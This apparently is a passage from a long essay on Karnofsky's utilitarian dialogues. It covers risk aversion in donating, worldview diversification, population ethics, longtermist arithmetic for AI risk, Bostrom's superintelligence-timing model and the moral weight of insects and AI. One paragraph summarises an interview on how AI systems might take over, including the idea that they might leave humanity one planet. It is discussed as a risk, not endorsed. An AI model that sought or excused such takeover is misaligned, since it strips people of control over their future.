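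Non-Utilitarian Holden also fears that the program he chooses might not work. Utilitarian Holden answers that this shouldn't particularly scare the beneficiaries. Suppose one option is guaranteed to help N people, while another has a 50% chance of helping 2N people and a 50% chance of helping nobody. Each of the 2N people has about a 50% chance of being helped either way. He calls risk aversion "a fundamentally selfish impulse" that makes sense for personal spending but not for donations.

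A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this doesn't address the theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to how things go if they go badly. This differs from diminishing returns, because it applies even if helping the millionth person is worth as much as helping the first. For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak's rule is

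value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that reflects the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse, and a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%.

A donor might face a choice between helping 500,000 people for certain and taking a 50% chance of helping 1,000,000. Both options help 500,000 people in expectation. But if the donor weights probabilities by r(p) = p², the gamble counts as only 0.25 × 1,000,000 = 250,000, so the donor chooses the certain option.

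The rule can also favor splitting a budget. Suppose two programs each have an independent 50% chance of working, and $1 billion spent on a working program helps 1,000,000 people. Giving everything to one program again counts as 250,000. Splitting the money equally gives a 75% chance of helping at least 500,000 people and a 25% chance of helping 500,000 more. That counts as 0.5625 × 500,000 + 0.0625 × 500,000 = 312,500, so the donor should split.

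In the first choice, however, if nobody knows which half of the million the certain option would help, each person has a 50% chance of being helped either way, as Utilitarian Holden says. If the gamble's chance of success rises to 70%, the gamble becomes better for every one of the million people, but the donor values it at only 0.49 × 1,000,000 = 490,000 and still rejects it. This conflict remains even if the beneficiaries use Buchak's rule themselves, since anyone would prefer a 70% chance of being helped to a 50% chance.

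So a donor who is risk-averse in this way must reject the ex ante win-win principle, which favors whatever improves everyone's prospects. Someone who already rejects that principle can accept this result, but can't defend the donor's caution as something the beneficiaries want. The argument is also weaker when everyone knows which 500,000 people the certain option would help, because the gamble is then much worse for those people.

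The commenter also noted a parallel between giving more weight to bad outcomes and giving more weight to people who are badly off. In a July conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for others and distributing benefits among them are closely connected problems. This connection can remove the preference for certainty in the first example. Helping 500,000 people for certain leaves the other half of the million with nothing. If the donor also applies r(p) = p² to the share of people helped, helping half of them counts as a quarter of helping them all, or 250,000, which is the same value as the gamble.

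Karnofsky agreed that he hadn't "comprehensively addressed risk aversion" and said he had only tried to show why the intuition in its favor might be misleading. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, makes a fuller case against risk aversion. He argues that choosing for others differs from choosing for oneself, and that people choosing for others should simply maximize expected welfare. In simple cases, this means giving to one charity, although Snowden thinks there may be other reasons to give to several in practice.

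### Risk to the donor's record and risk to the world

In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues distinguish two kinds of risk aversion. A donor may dislike risk in how good the world turns out to be, or in how much difference their own donation makes. In one example, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and thinks that bednets and deworming each have a 50% chance of doing no net good. Splitting the money reduces the chance that he achieves nothing to perhaps 25%. That makes sense if he is worried about his own impact, but the world already contains many other donors and risks, so splitting does little to reduce the risk in how good the world turns out to be.

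They show that worrying about one's own impact can lead to choices that are worse for the world. Here is a version of their example, in which a coin flip determines how good the world will be:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 for certain, while B has an equal chance of adding 21 or nothing. A donor who applies r(p) = p² to their own impact values A at 10 and B at 5.25, so they choose A. But the world ends up with an equal chance of 20 or 10 under A, and of 21 or 10 under B, so anyone who cared only about the world would choose B.

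The problem can also arise between donors. Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. Their gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both gamble, they save four lives in total. If both choose the safe option because they are cautious about their own impact, they also save four lives but cause two small harms. Greaves and colleagues call such motives "pseudo-benevolence" and suggest that these donors may really want their own lives to be more meaningful. They don't say that acting on such motives is always wrong, since considerations other than benevolence may matter too.

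This supports Utilitarian Holden's view that cautious giving can be about the donor, but it doesn't apply to people who are averse to risk in how the world turns out. They should consider what everyone else is funding, and might well give everything to one neglected program that protects against an especially bad outcome. This kind of risk aversion therefore isn't a reliable argument for splitting a budget.

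It can also have very unwelcome implications. Pettigrew points out in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* that most efforts to make a long, happy future more likely also make a long, miserable one more likely, even if by less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20. But with r(p) = p², its value is −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, so extinction looks better.

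Pettigrew argues that morality requires us to be risk-averse, and shows that a risk-averse rule can favor hastening extinction. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the argument's consequentialism or its way of valuing outcomes, but Pettigrew doesn't take a position on what to conclude. The result is a reason to hesitate before adopting Buchak's rule just to avoid spending everything on bednets.

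### Worldview diversification in practice

Karnofsky didn't put Open Philanthropy's whole budget into one cause. His *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why the foundation supported several worldviews, which are sets of highly debatable beliefs that each favor a certain kind of giving. One might favor helping the global poor, another helping farm animals, and another reducing the risk of global catastrophes.

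Karnofsky gave an example of how a common scale can lead to all-or-nothing choices. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at corporations could spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, the campaigns provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for every cent. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity. If a human year is worth 100 times as much as a hen year, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, but if hens don't matter morally, the campaigns do none. The two options do similar amounts of good per dollar only if the value of a hen's life relative to a human's falls within a narrow range.

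Karnofsky wrote that the foundation aimed to be risk neutral, but he still favored diversifying, partly because of diminishing returns. He guessed that in areas such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving the whole budget to the best one would do 10 units of good, while splitting it equally would do 14. Splitting would do less good if one worldview were thousands of times better than the rest. But given how unsure he was about the estimates, and even about how to calculate expected value, Karnofsky tended to think the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable.

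In 2016, he also used a veil of ignorance. He imagined people with incompatible values making an agreement before they knew who would be rich. They might agree that anyone who ended up with far more money than the others should spend some of it on the others' causes. Because of diminishing returns, this would help those causes a lot and set back the rich person's own cause relatively little. The thought experiment favored several causes because these people disagreed about what counts as a benefit, whereas people behind the veil in the 2022 essay agree on that but don't know who will benefit.

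Diversification also had practical advantages, such as building expertise in many areas in case the foundation changed its mind. Karnofsky didn't recommend diversifying to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

The essay is partly compatible with the foundation's policy of worldview diversification, since the $1 billion example compares only ways of helping humans in the near term. But the policy keeps money available for other causes even if one cause looks best on a common scale, which conflicts with the essay's broader claim that the chance to help enough animals or future people could outweigh everything else.

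Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, but the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has kept this approach. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an approach that includes animals. It emphasizes that these worldviews may have no common scale, and accepts that the foundation will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that staff try to use shared units within each area but divide the budget between areas according to how much weight they give each worldview. The foundation has no precise formula for this.

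Global health has received the largest share of Coefficient Giving's money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the foundation directed over $1 billion in 2025 and increased its funding for technical AI safety from $46 million to $157 million. In July, the foundation announced an increase in its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

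The foundation describes this as a one-off surge. It expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years and wants to fund good opportunities now, while saving lives is cheaper. It is also halving its own cost-effectiveness threshold for global health and wellbeing grants, and expects the extra money to bring GiveWell's threshold closer to its own. Berger thinks GiveWell's relatively safe, evidence-backed grants add modestly valuable diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the foundation's global health and wellbeing work, thinks the comparison of thresholds already accounts for that.

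## Future people and the case for working on AI risk, March 2022 to 2026

The beach days and the bednets all go to people who already exist. In Karnofsky's next dialogue in the series, *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* (March 2022), Utilitarian Holden extends the argument to people who may never be born. The two speakers debate why human extinction would be bad. It would kill the 8 billion people alive today and prevent an enormous number of others from ever living, and the speakers disagree about whether that second loss counts.

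### 100 million expected lives

Utilitarian Holden supposes that about 10¹⁸ people will ever live if humanity avoids extinction and perhaps spreads across the galaxy. If that future has only a 1% chance of happening, the expected number is still 10¹⁶. Someone who works on today's problems might, with great success, prevent 10,000 early deaths. Someone who works on extinction might lower the risk by 1% of 1% of 1% of 1%, which is 1 in 100 million:

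10¹⁸ × 0.01 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

That is 100 million expected lives, or 10,000 times as many. In Utilitarian Holden's view, anyone who still chooses today's problems treats a living person as more than 10,000 times as important as a future one.

The result depends entirely on which people count. If only the 8 billion people now living do, the same tiny cut in risk saves 80 lives in expectation, and preventing 10,000 deaths is 125 times as good. Harsanyi's theorem can't settle whether being born is a benefit, because it assumes a fixed set of people.

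Non-Utilitarian Holden objects that making someone's existence more likely doesn't benefit that person, though he doesn't consider future people less valuable. He also wonders whether the argument obliges everyone to have as many children as possible. Utilitarian Holden says it doesn't, because thin utilitarianism covers donations and careers and leaves room for other values, such as reproductive autonomy, in decisions about having children. He adds that the long-run population depends far more on whether humanity survives than on how many children people have now.

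### Can extra people be neutral?

Utilitarian Holden replies with the example of climate change. If its worst effects are 80 years away, most of the victims aren't alive yet. Non-Utilitarian Holden cares about them, but says this case is different because climate policy affects how well their lives go, not whether they exist. Climate policy also affects who exists, though, because any large policy changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilizes which egg. After a few generations, a world that limits climate change contains different people from a world that doesn't, so nobody in the hotter world would have had a better life in the cooler one. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

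Non-Utilitarian Holden retreats to a more careful position. For a given number of people, it is better if they are well off, but adding more people with reasonably good lives is neutral. Utilitarian Holden tests this with three possible futures, rating the quality of each life out of 10:

| World | Population | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 8 |
| B | 5 billion, plus another 5 billion | 8.1 for the first group, 7 for the second |
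| C | 10 billion | 8 |

World B seems better than World A, since the first 5 billion people are slightly better off and the extra people make no difference. World C seems better than World B, since half the population loses 0.1 and the other half gains 1. By transitivity, C is better than A. But C is A with twice as many people, so adding the extra people wasn't neutral after all. This is a version of the "mere addition paradox".

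One response is that worlds with different populations can't be ranked, so B is neither better nor worse than A. This blocks the first step, but it also means that the gain to the first 5 billion people in B doesn't count as an improvement, because it comes with extra people whose addition makes no difference. Non-Utilitarian Holden suggests instead that extra people might be a bad thing. Utilitarian Holden points out that, if so, human extinction would be wonderful.

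The second challenge starts from the fact that nearly everyone thinks it would be good to prevent a distant dystopia whose inhabitants wish they had never been born. If preventing bad lives is good but preventing good lives is neutral, this asymmetry makes every birth a gamble with a possible loss and no possible gain. Suppose humanity's survival leads to a flourishing civilization of 10¹⁸ people with 99% probability and to an equally large dystopia with 1% probability. Someone who gives no weight to the good lives should then hope for extinction, and anyone who accepts the gamble must think the flourishing civilization is at least about 1% as good as the dystopia is bad.

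Non-Utilitarian Holden could answer that he opposes extinction because it would kill everyone alive. On a single scale, that isn't enough, because a 1% chance of 10¹⁸ terrible lives amounts to 10¹⁶ of them in expectation, more than a million for each person now living. So the challenge works well against someone who already adds up harms without limit, but less well against a pluralist, who can say that killing 8 billion people is wrong for reasons that don't depend on this sum.

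### No theory without a cost

Non-Utilitarian Holden then attacks with the "very repugnant conclusion", the comparison that Matt Ball later objected to. In it, a world with 10¹⁸ horribly suffering people (World E) is better than one with 10¹⁸ flourishing people if World E also contains enough mediocre lives. For example, if a flourishing life is worth 8, a horrible one −10 and a mediocre one 0.1 (invented values), World E has the higher total once it contains more than 1.8 × 10²⁰ mediocre lives.

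Utilitarian Holden accepts this. The philosopher Derek Parfit hoped for a "theory X" that would avoid all such results. Nobody has found one, and philosophers have proved impossibility theorems showing that several of the most appealing principles about population contradict one another. Since every option is strange, Utilitarian Holden chooses the total view, which aims for the largest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. He likes its simplicity, and he suspects that people reject the very repugnant conclusion because they can't grasp such huge numbers. He also asks the reader to imagine that someone made sacrifices a thousand years ago to save the reader's ancestors, and argues that the reader's own existence is surely part of the good that person did.

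The theorems show that every theory has implications that are hard to accept, but not that the total view's are the easiest to accept, and simplicity is a weak reason to accept a world full of torment. The ancestor example is also weaker than it looks, because only people who exist can be glad that they do, and if the rescue had failed, no descendants would exist to regret it.

Non-Utilitarian Holden suggests that extra lives matter up to some point and then matter less. Utilitarian Holden answers that this breaks the rules of other-centered ethics. Non-Utilitarian Holden grants that the case would do well in a philosophy seminar but says he feels "tricked/talked into seeing no alternative". He says he doesn't need a theory of population to prevent deaths and improve schools. He is refusing the argument more than rebutting it, but that is reasonable for somebody who trusts the judgment that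 bednets are good more than any of the principles that led to World E.

### Creating a life and saving one

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell rejects the choice between counting potential people fully and not counting them at all. He argues that funding fertility treatment is no substitute for funding bednets, even if each produces one more living child. In his view, we have an impersonal reason to want more good lives in the world, which applies to both children. We also have a person-directed reason to help individuals who exist or will exist whatever we do, which applies only to the child at risk of malaria.

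In a discussion of the proposal, a reader expressed it as a coefficient between 0 and 1, representing the value of creating a new life as a fraction of the value of saving an existing one. The coefficient is 1 on the total view and 0 on a view that counts only existing people. Chappell would be most comfortable with about 0.5 but could be persuaded to accept anything from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

This barely affects the comparison in the dialogue. With a coefficient of 0.2, the 100 million expected lives count as 20 million, still 2,000 times as many as the 10,000 deaths prevented. The coefficient would have to fall below 1 in 10,000 for preventing those deaths to count for more. Chappell is therefore right that longtermism, the view that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in decisions today, doesn't require the total view. But the proposal doesn't answer Non-Utilitarian Holden's main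 complaint, which is that potential people swamp everyone else.

### Karnofsky's verdict

Karnofsky finds Utilitarian Holden "compelling, but not wholly convincing". If Utilitarian Holden's arguments were the only ones for reducing existential risk, Karnofsky would spend a chunk of $1 billion on it, but probably not the majority. He had become more sympathetic to some of Utilitarian Holden's unusual views, but also less sure that an ethics has to be other-centered or future-proof. He planned to argue later that both ideals are probably unattainable.

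Karnofsky made a separate case for working on AI risk in an earlier series, *Most Important Century*, and says it doesn't depend on unusual views about population. He thinks the risks from advanced AI are very large and very neglected, and would be worth working on even with much more modest estimates of how many people they affect. He is less convinced that anyone should focus on the risks if they were tiny.

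If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 800,000 is worth as much as preventing 10,000 deaths. To match the 500,000 deaths averted in the bednet example, $1 billion spent on AI risk would have to lower that chance by 1 in 16,000. If the chance were 5%, this would mean reducing it by 1/800 of its value.

That sounds achievable for a neglected problem, since $1 billion is more than six times what Coefficient Giving reported spending on technical AI safety in its latest annual figures. But nobody can measure whether a grant has removed one part in 800 of a risk, while GiveWell can at least estimate deaths from malaria. The case moves the dispute from ethics to forecasting, where Karnofsky evidently feels more confident.

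### Second thoughts about maximizing

Karnofsky had promised that Non-Utilitarian Holden would raise more sophisticated objections in later dialogues, but it isn't clear that he ever published them in that form. In September 2022, he published a warning to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), Karnofsky argued that maximizing anything means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is sure it is the right thing to maximize. Effective altruists are trying to maximize the good, which they can't define or measure. Some think that the more people there are in the long run, the better, while others think nearly the opposite. These groups would be enemies if everyone acted on such views without restraint.

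Karnofsky also worried about honesty, because utilitarians disagree about whether their theory favors telling the truth and keeping promises when lying would bring in more donations. He thought that even if 80% of the movement concluded that it does, the other 20% would make the community noticeably less trustworthy than similar ones. He believed most effective altruists avoided this problem because they were reasonable people with mixed values, whose writing was "much more one-dimensional" than their behavior. He asked for a constant effort to add pluralism and moderation.

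A commenter replied that most of the pressure is already toward moderation, because people want to be liked, to live normal lives and to avoid embarrassing the movement. That November, FTX, the crypto exchange founded by one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. Karnofsky later said he was more concerned about these dynamics and would now write less reassuringly about how well effective altruists avoid them.

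None of this refutes the button argument or the case for bednets. Karnofsky's thin utilitarianism already left promises and honesty outside its scope. The later essay concerns the effects of many people adopting a maximizing goal, and a goal can be correct even if spreading it does harm. Still, the essay undermines the hope of confining one-dimensional reasoning to donations, because raising money for a good cause can itself tempt people to lie.

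He went further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) lists among its topics his case against "hardcore utilitarianism" and what actually motivates him. He argued that one can be extremely concerned about AI without assuming that any system will ever be smarter than a human, because companies could copy human-level systems until they outnumbered people. He said that if society had time to adapt to AI as it arrived, he would be tempted to work on other problems. He also doubted that AI systems with their own values would necessarily kill everyone after taking over, since they would give up little by leaving humanity one planet.

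By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, where his wife is president, and he acknowledged the financial stake this gives him. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10, but put the odds of things going well at roughly even. His reasons concerned the speed of change and the arrival of a second advanced species. Because the danger he describes is so large, his case for working on AI risk does not depend on counting 10¹⁸ potential people.

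### Bostrom on the people now alive

Whether potential people count matters much more when the question is how fast to build AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to establish the longtermist argument, and Karnofsky's dialogue cites his estimate that well over 10⁴⁶ people, including digital ones, could exist. But Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who already exist. It compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

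The simplest version of his model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

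Waiting can make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula recommends waiting a little over nine years and launching with the risk at about 19%. By then, another year would reduce the risk by slightly less than two percentage points. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, but some of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting another year equals the gain in safety.

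More elaborate versions discount the future, allow for a better quality of life, or assume that an extra year is worth less to someone who already expects many. Most still favor short delays. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the technology becomes available, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Giving priority to the worse off shortens the recommended delay, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose.

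If we include Utilitarian Holden's 10¹⁶ expected people, the extra year that was a matter of indifference at 19% is worth almost 190 trillion expected lives, against some 62 million deaths at today's rate of 170,000 a day. Chappell's coefficient wouldn't change that conclusion. A case for AI safety that rests on living people alone can justify spending a great deal to make AI safer, but it may not justify waiting very long, because it also has to count the people whom AI might save.

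Bostrom doesn't present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as his overall view. In his introductory note to the version on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, he says that he had planned an analysis including future generations but set it aside, and that it "might never get done". In the discussion below the post, he added that he wouldn't defend a focus on existing people as the correct stance, but that it might be one faction in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views share influence over a decision.

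In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability while publishing an argument that policymakers may take literally. He objects that many living people care about future generations, so a model of what the living want can't leave those generations out. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a substantial risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to reach the age of 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Other readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely long lives are without superintelligence, although he concedes that a breakthrough against aging could justify a much longer wait. One of Bostrom's defenders said that any theory on which potential people make the living count for almost nothing isn't worth taking seriously, the same complaint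 Non-Utilitarian Holden makes.

Häggström's point about consent also applies to Karnofsky's essay. The win-win principle is about whether a gamble is better for people, regardless of whether anyone asked for their consent.

### Insects and AI systems

Animals and AI systems could also form a utility legion, since Karnofsky's sentientism covers them as well as future humans. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2026) shows how quickly ordinary-sounding premises lead to this result for insects. Suppose that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, and that an insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity. The world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects would then count for at least as much as 10¹³ humans, more than 1,000 times the human population. Even with a 10% chance that insects feel anything,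 their interests would outweigh ours by more than 100 to 1.

The argument about AI doesn't require adding up pleasures. Many deontologists accept that anything able to deliberate consciously at a human level deserves at least equal rights, and future AI systems may have that ability. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also question the usual defense of human priority. If people rank above ants because they are more rational and have deeper emotions, a machine that surpassed people in both should rank above them, unless the only threshold that matters is just below the human level, which would be suspiciously convenient.

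Creating new insects is a further step, and it takes the argument back to extra lives. Schwitzgebel, in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), borrows from a novel the idea of a fly bred to spend its few hours of adult life in bliss. He assumes a 1-in-1,000 chance that such flies are conscious, and that each one then has a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. If 100 million flies a day cost as much as supporting one person, then over a human lifetime of 100,000 days the flies provide

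0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000

times as much expected pleasure as the person. (Schwitzgebel gives the answer as 1,000, but his figures multiply to 10,000.) He invites readers who dislike this result to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken. Someone who denies that potential beings count can also reject it, though that reply does nothing for the 10¹⁹ insects already here.

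The philosopher Jeff Sebo accepts in principle that a large enough population of happy insects would be better than a population of humans, and calls this the "rebugnant conclusion". In practice he would keep humans around, because wild insects probably experience more suffering than pleasure and would need human help to do better. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that such reasons are temporary, since they would no longer apply once somebody could run the insect farm, or the server farm, without humans.

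They disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to think that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather revise any principle that implies this. Utilitarian Holden would have to side with the first, and he would then face a problem that the bednet example didn't raise. If several legions were competing for the same $1 billion, the choice among insects, future humans and digital minds would depend on guesses about consciousness and population that could be wrong by a factor of a million.
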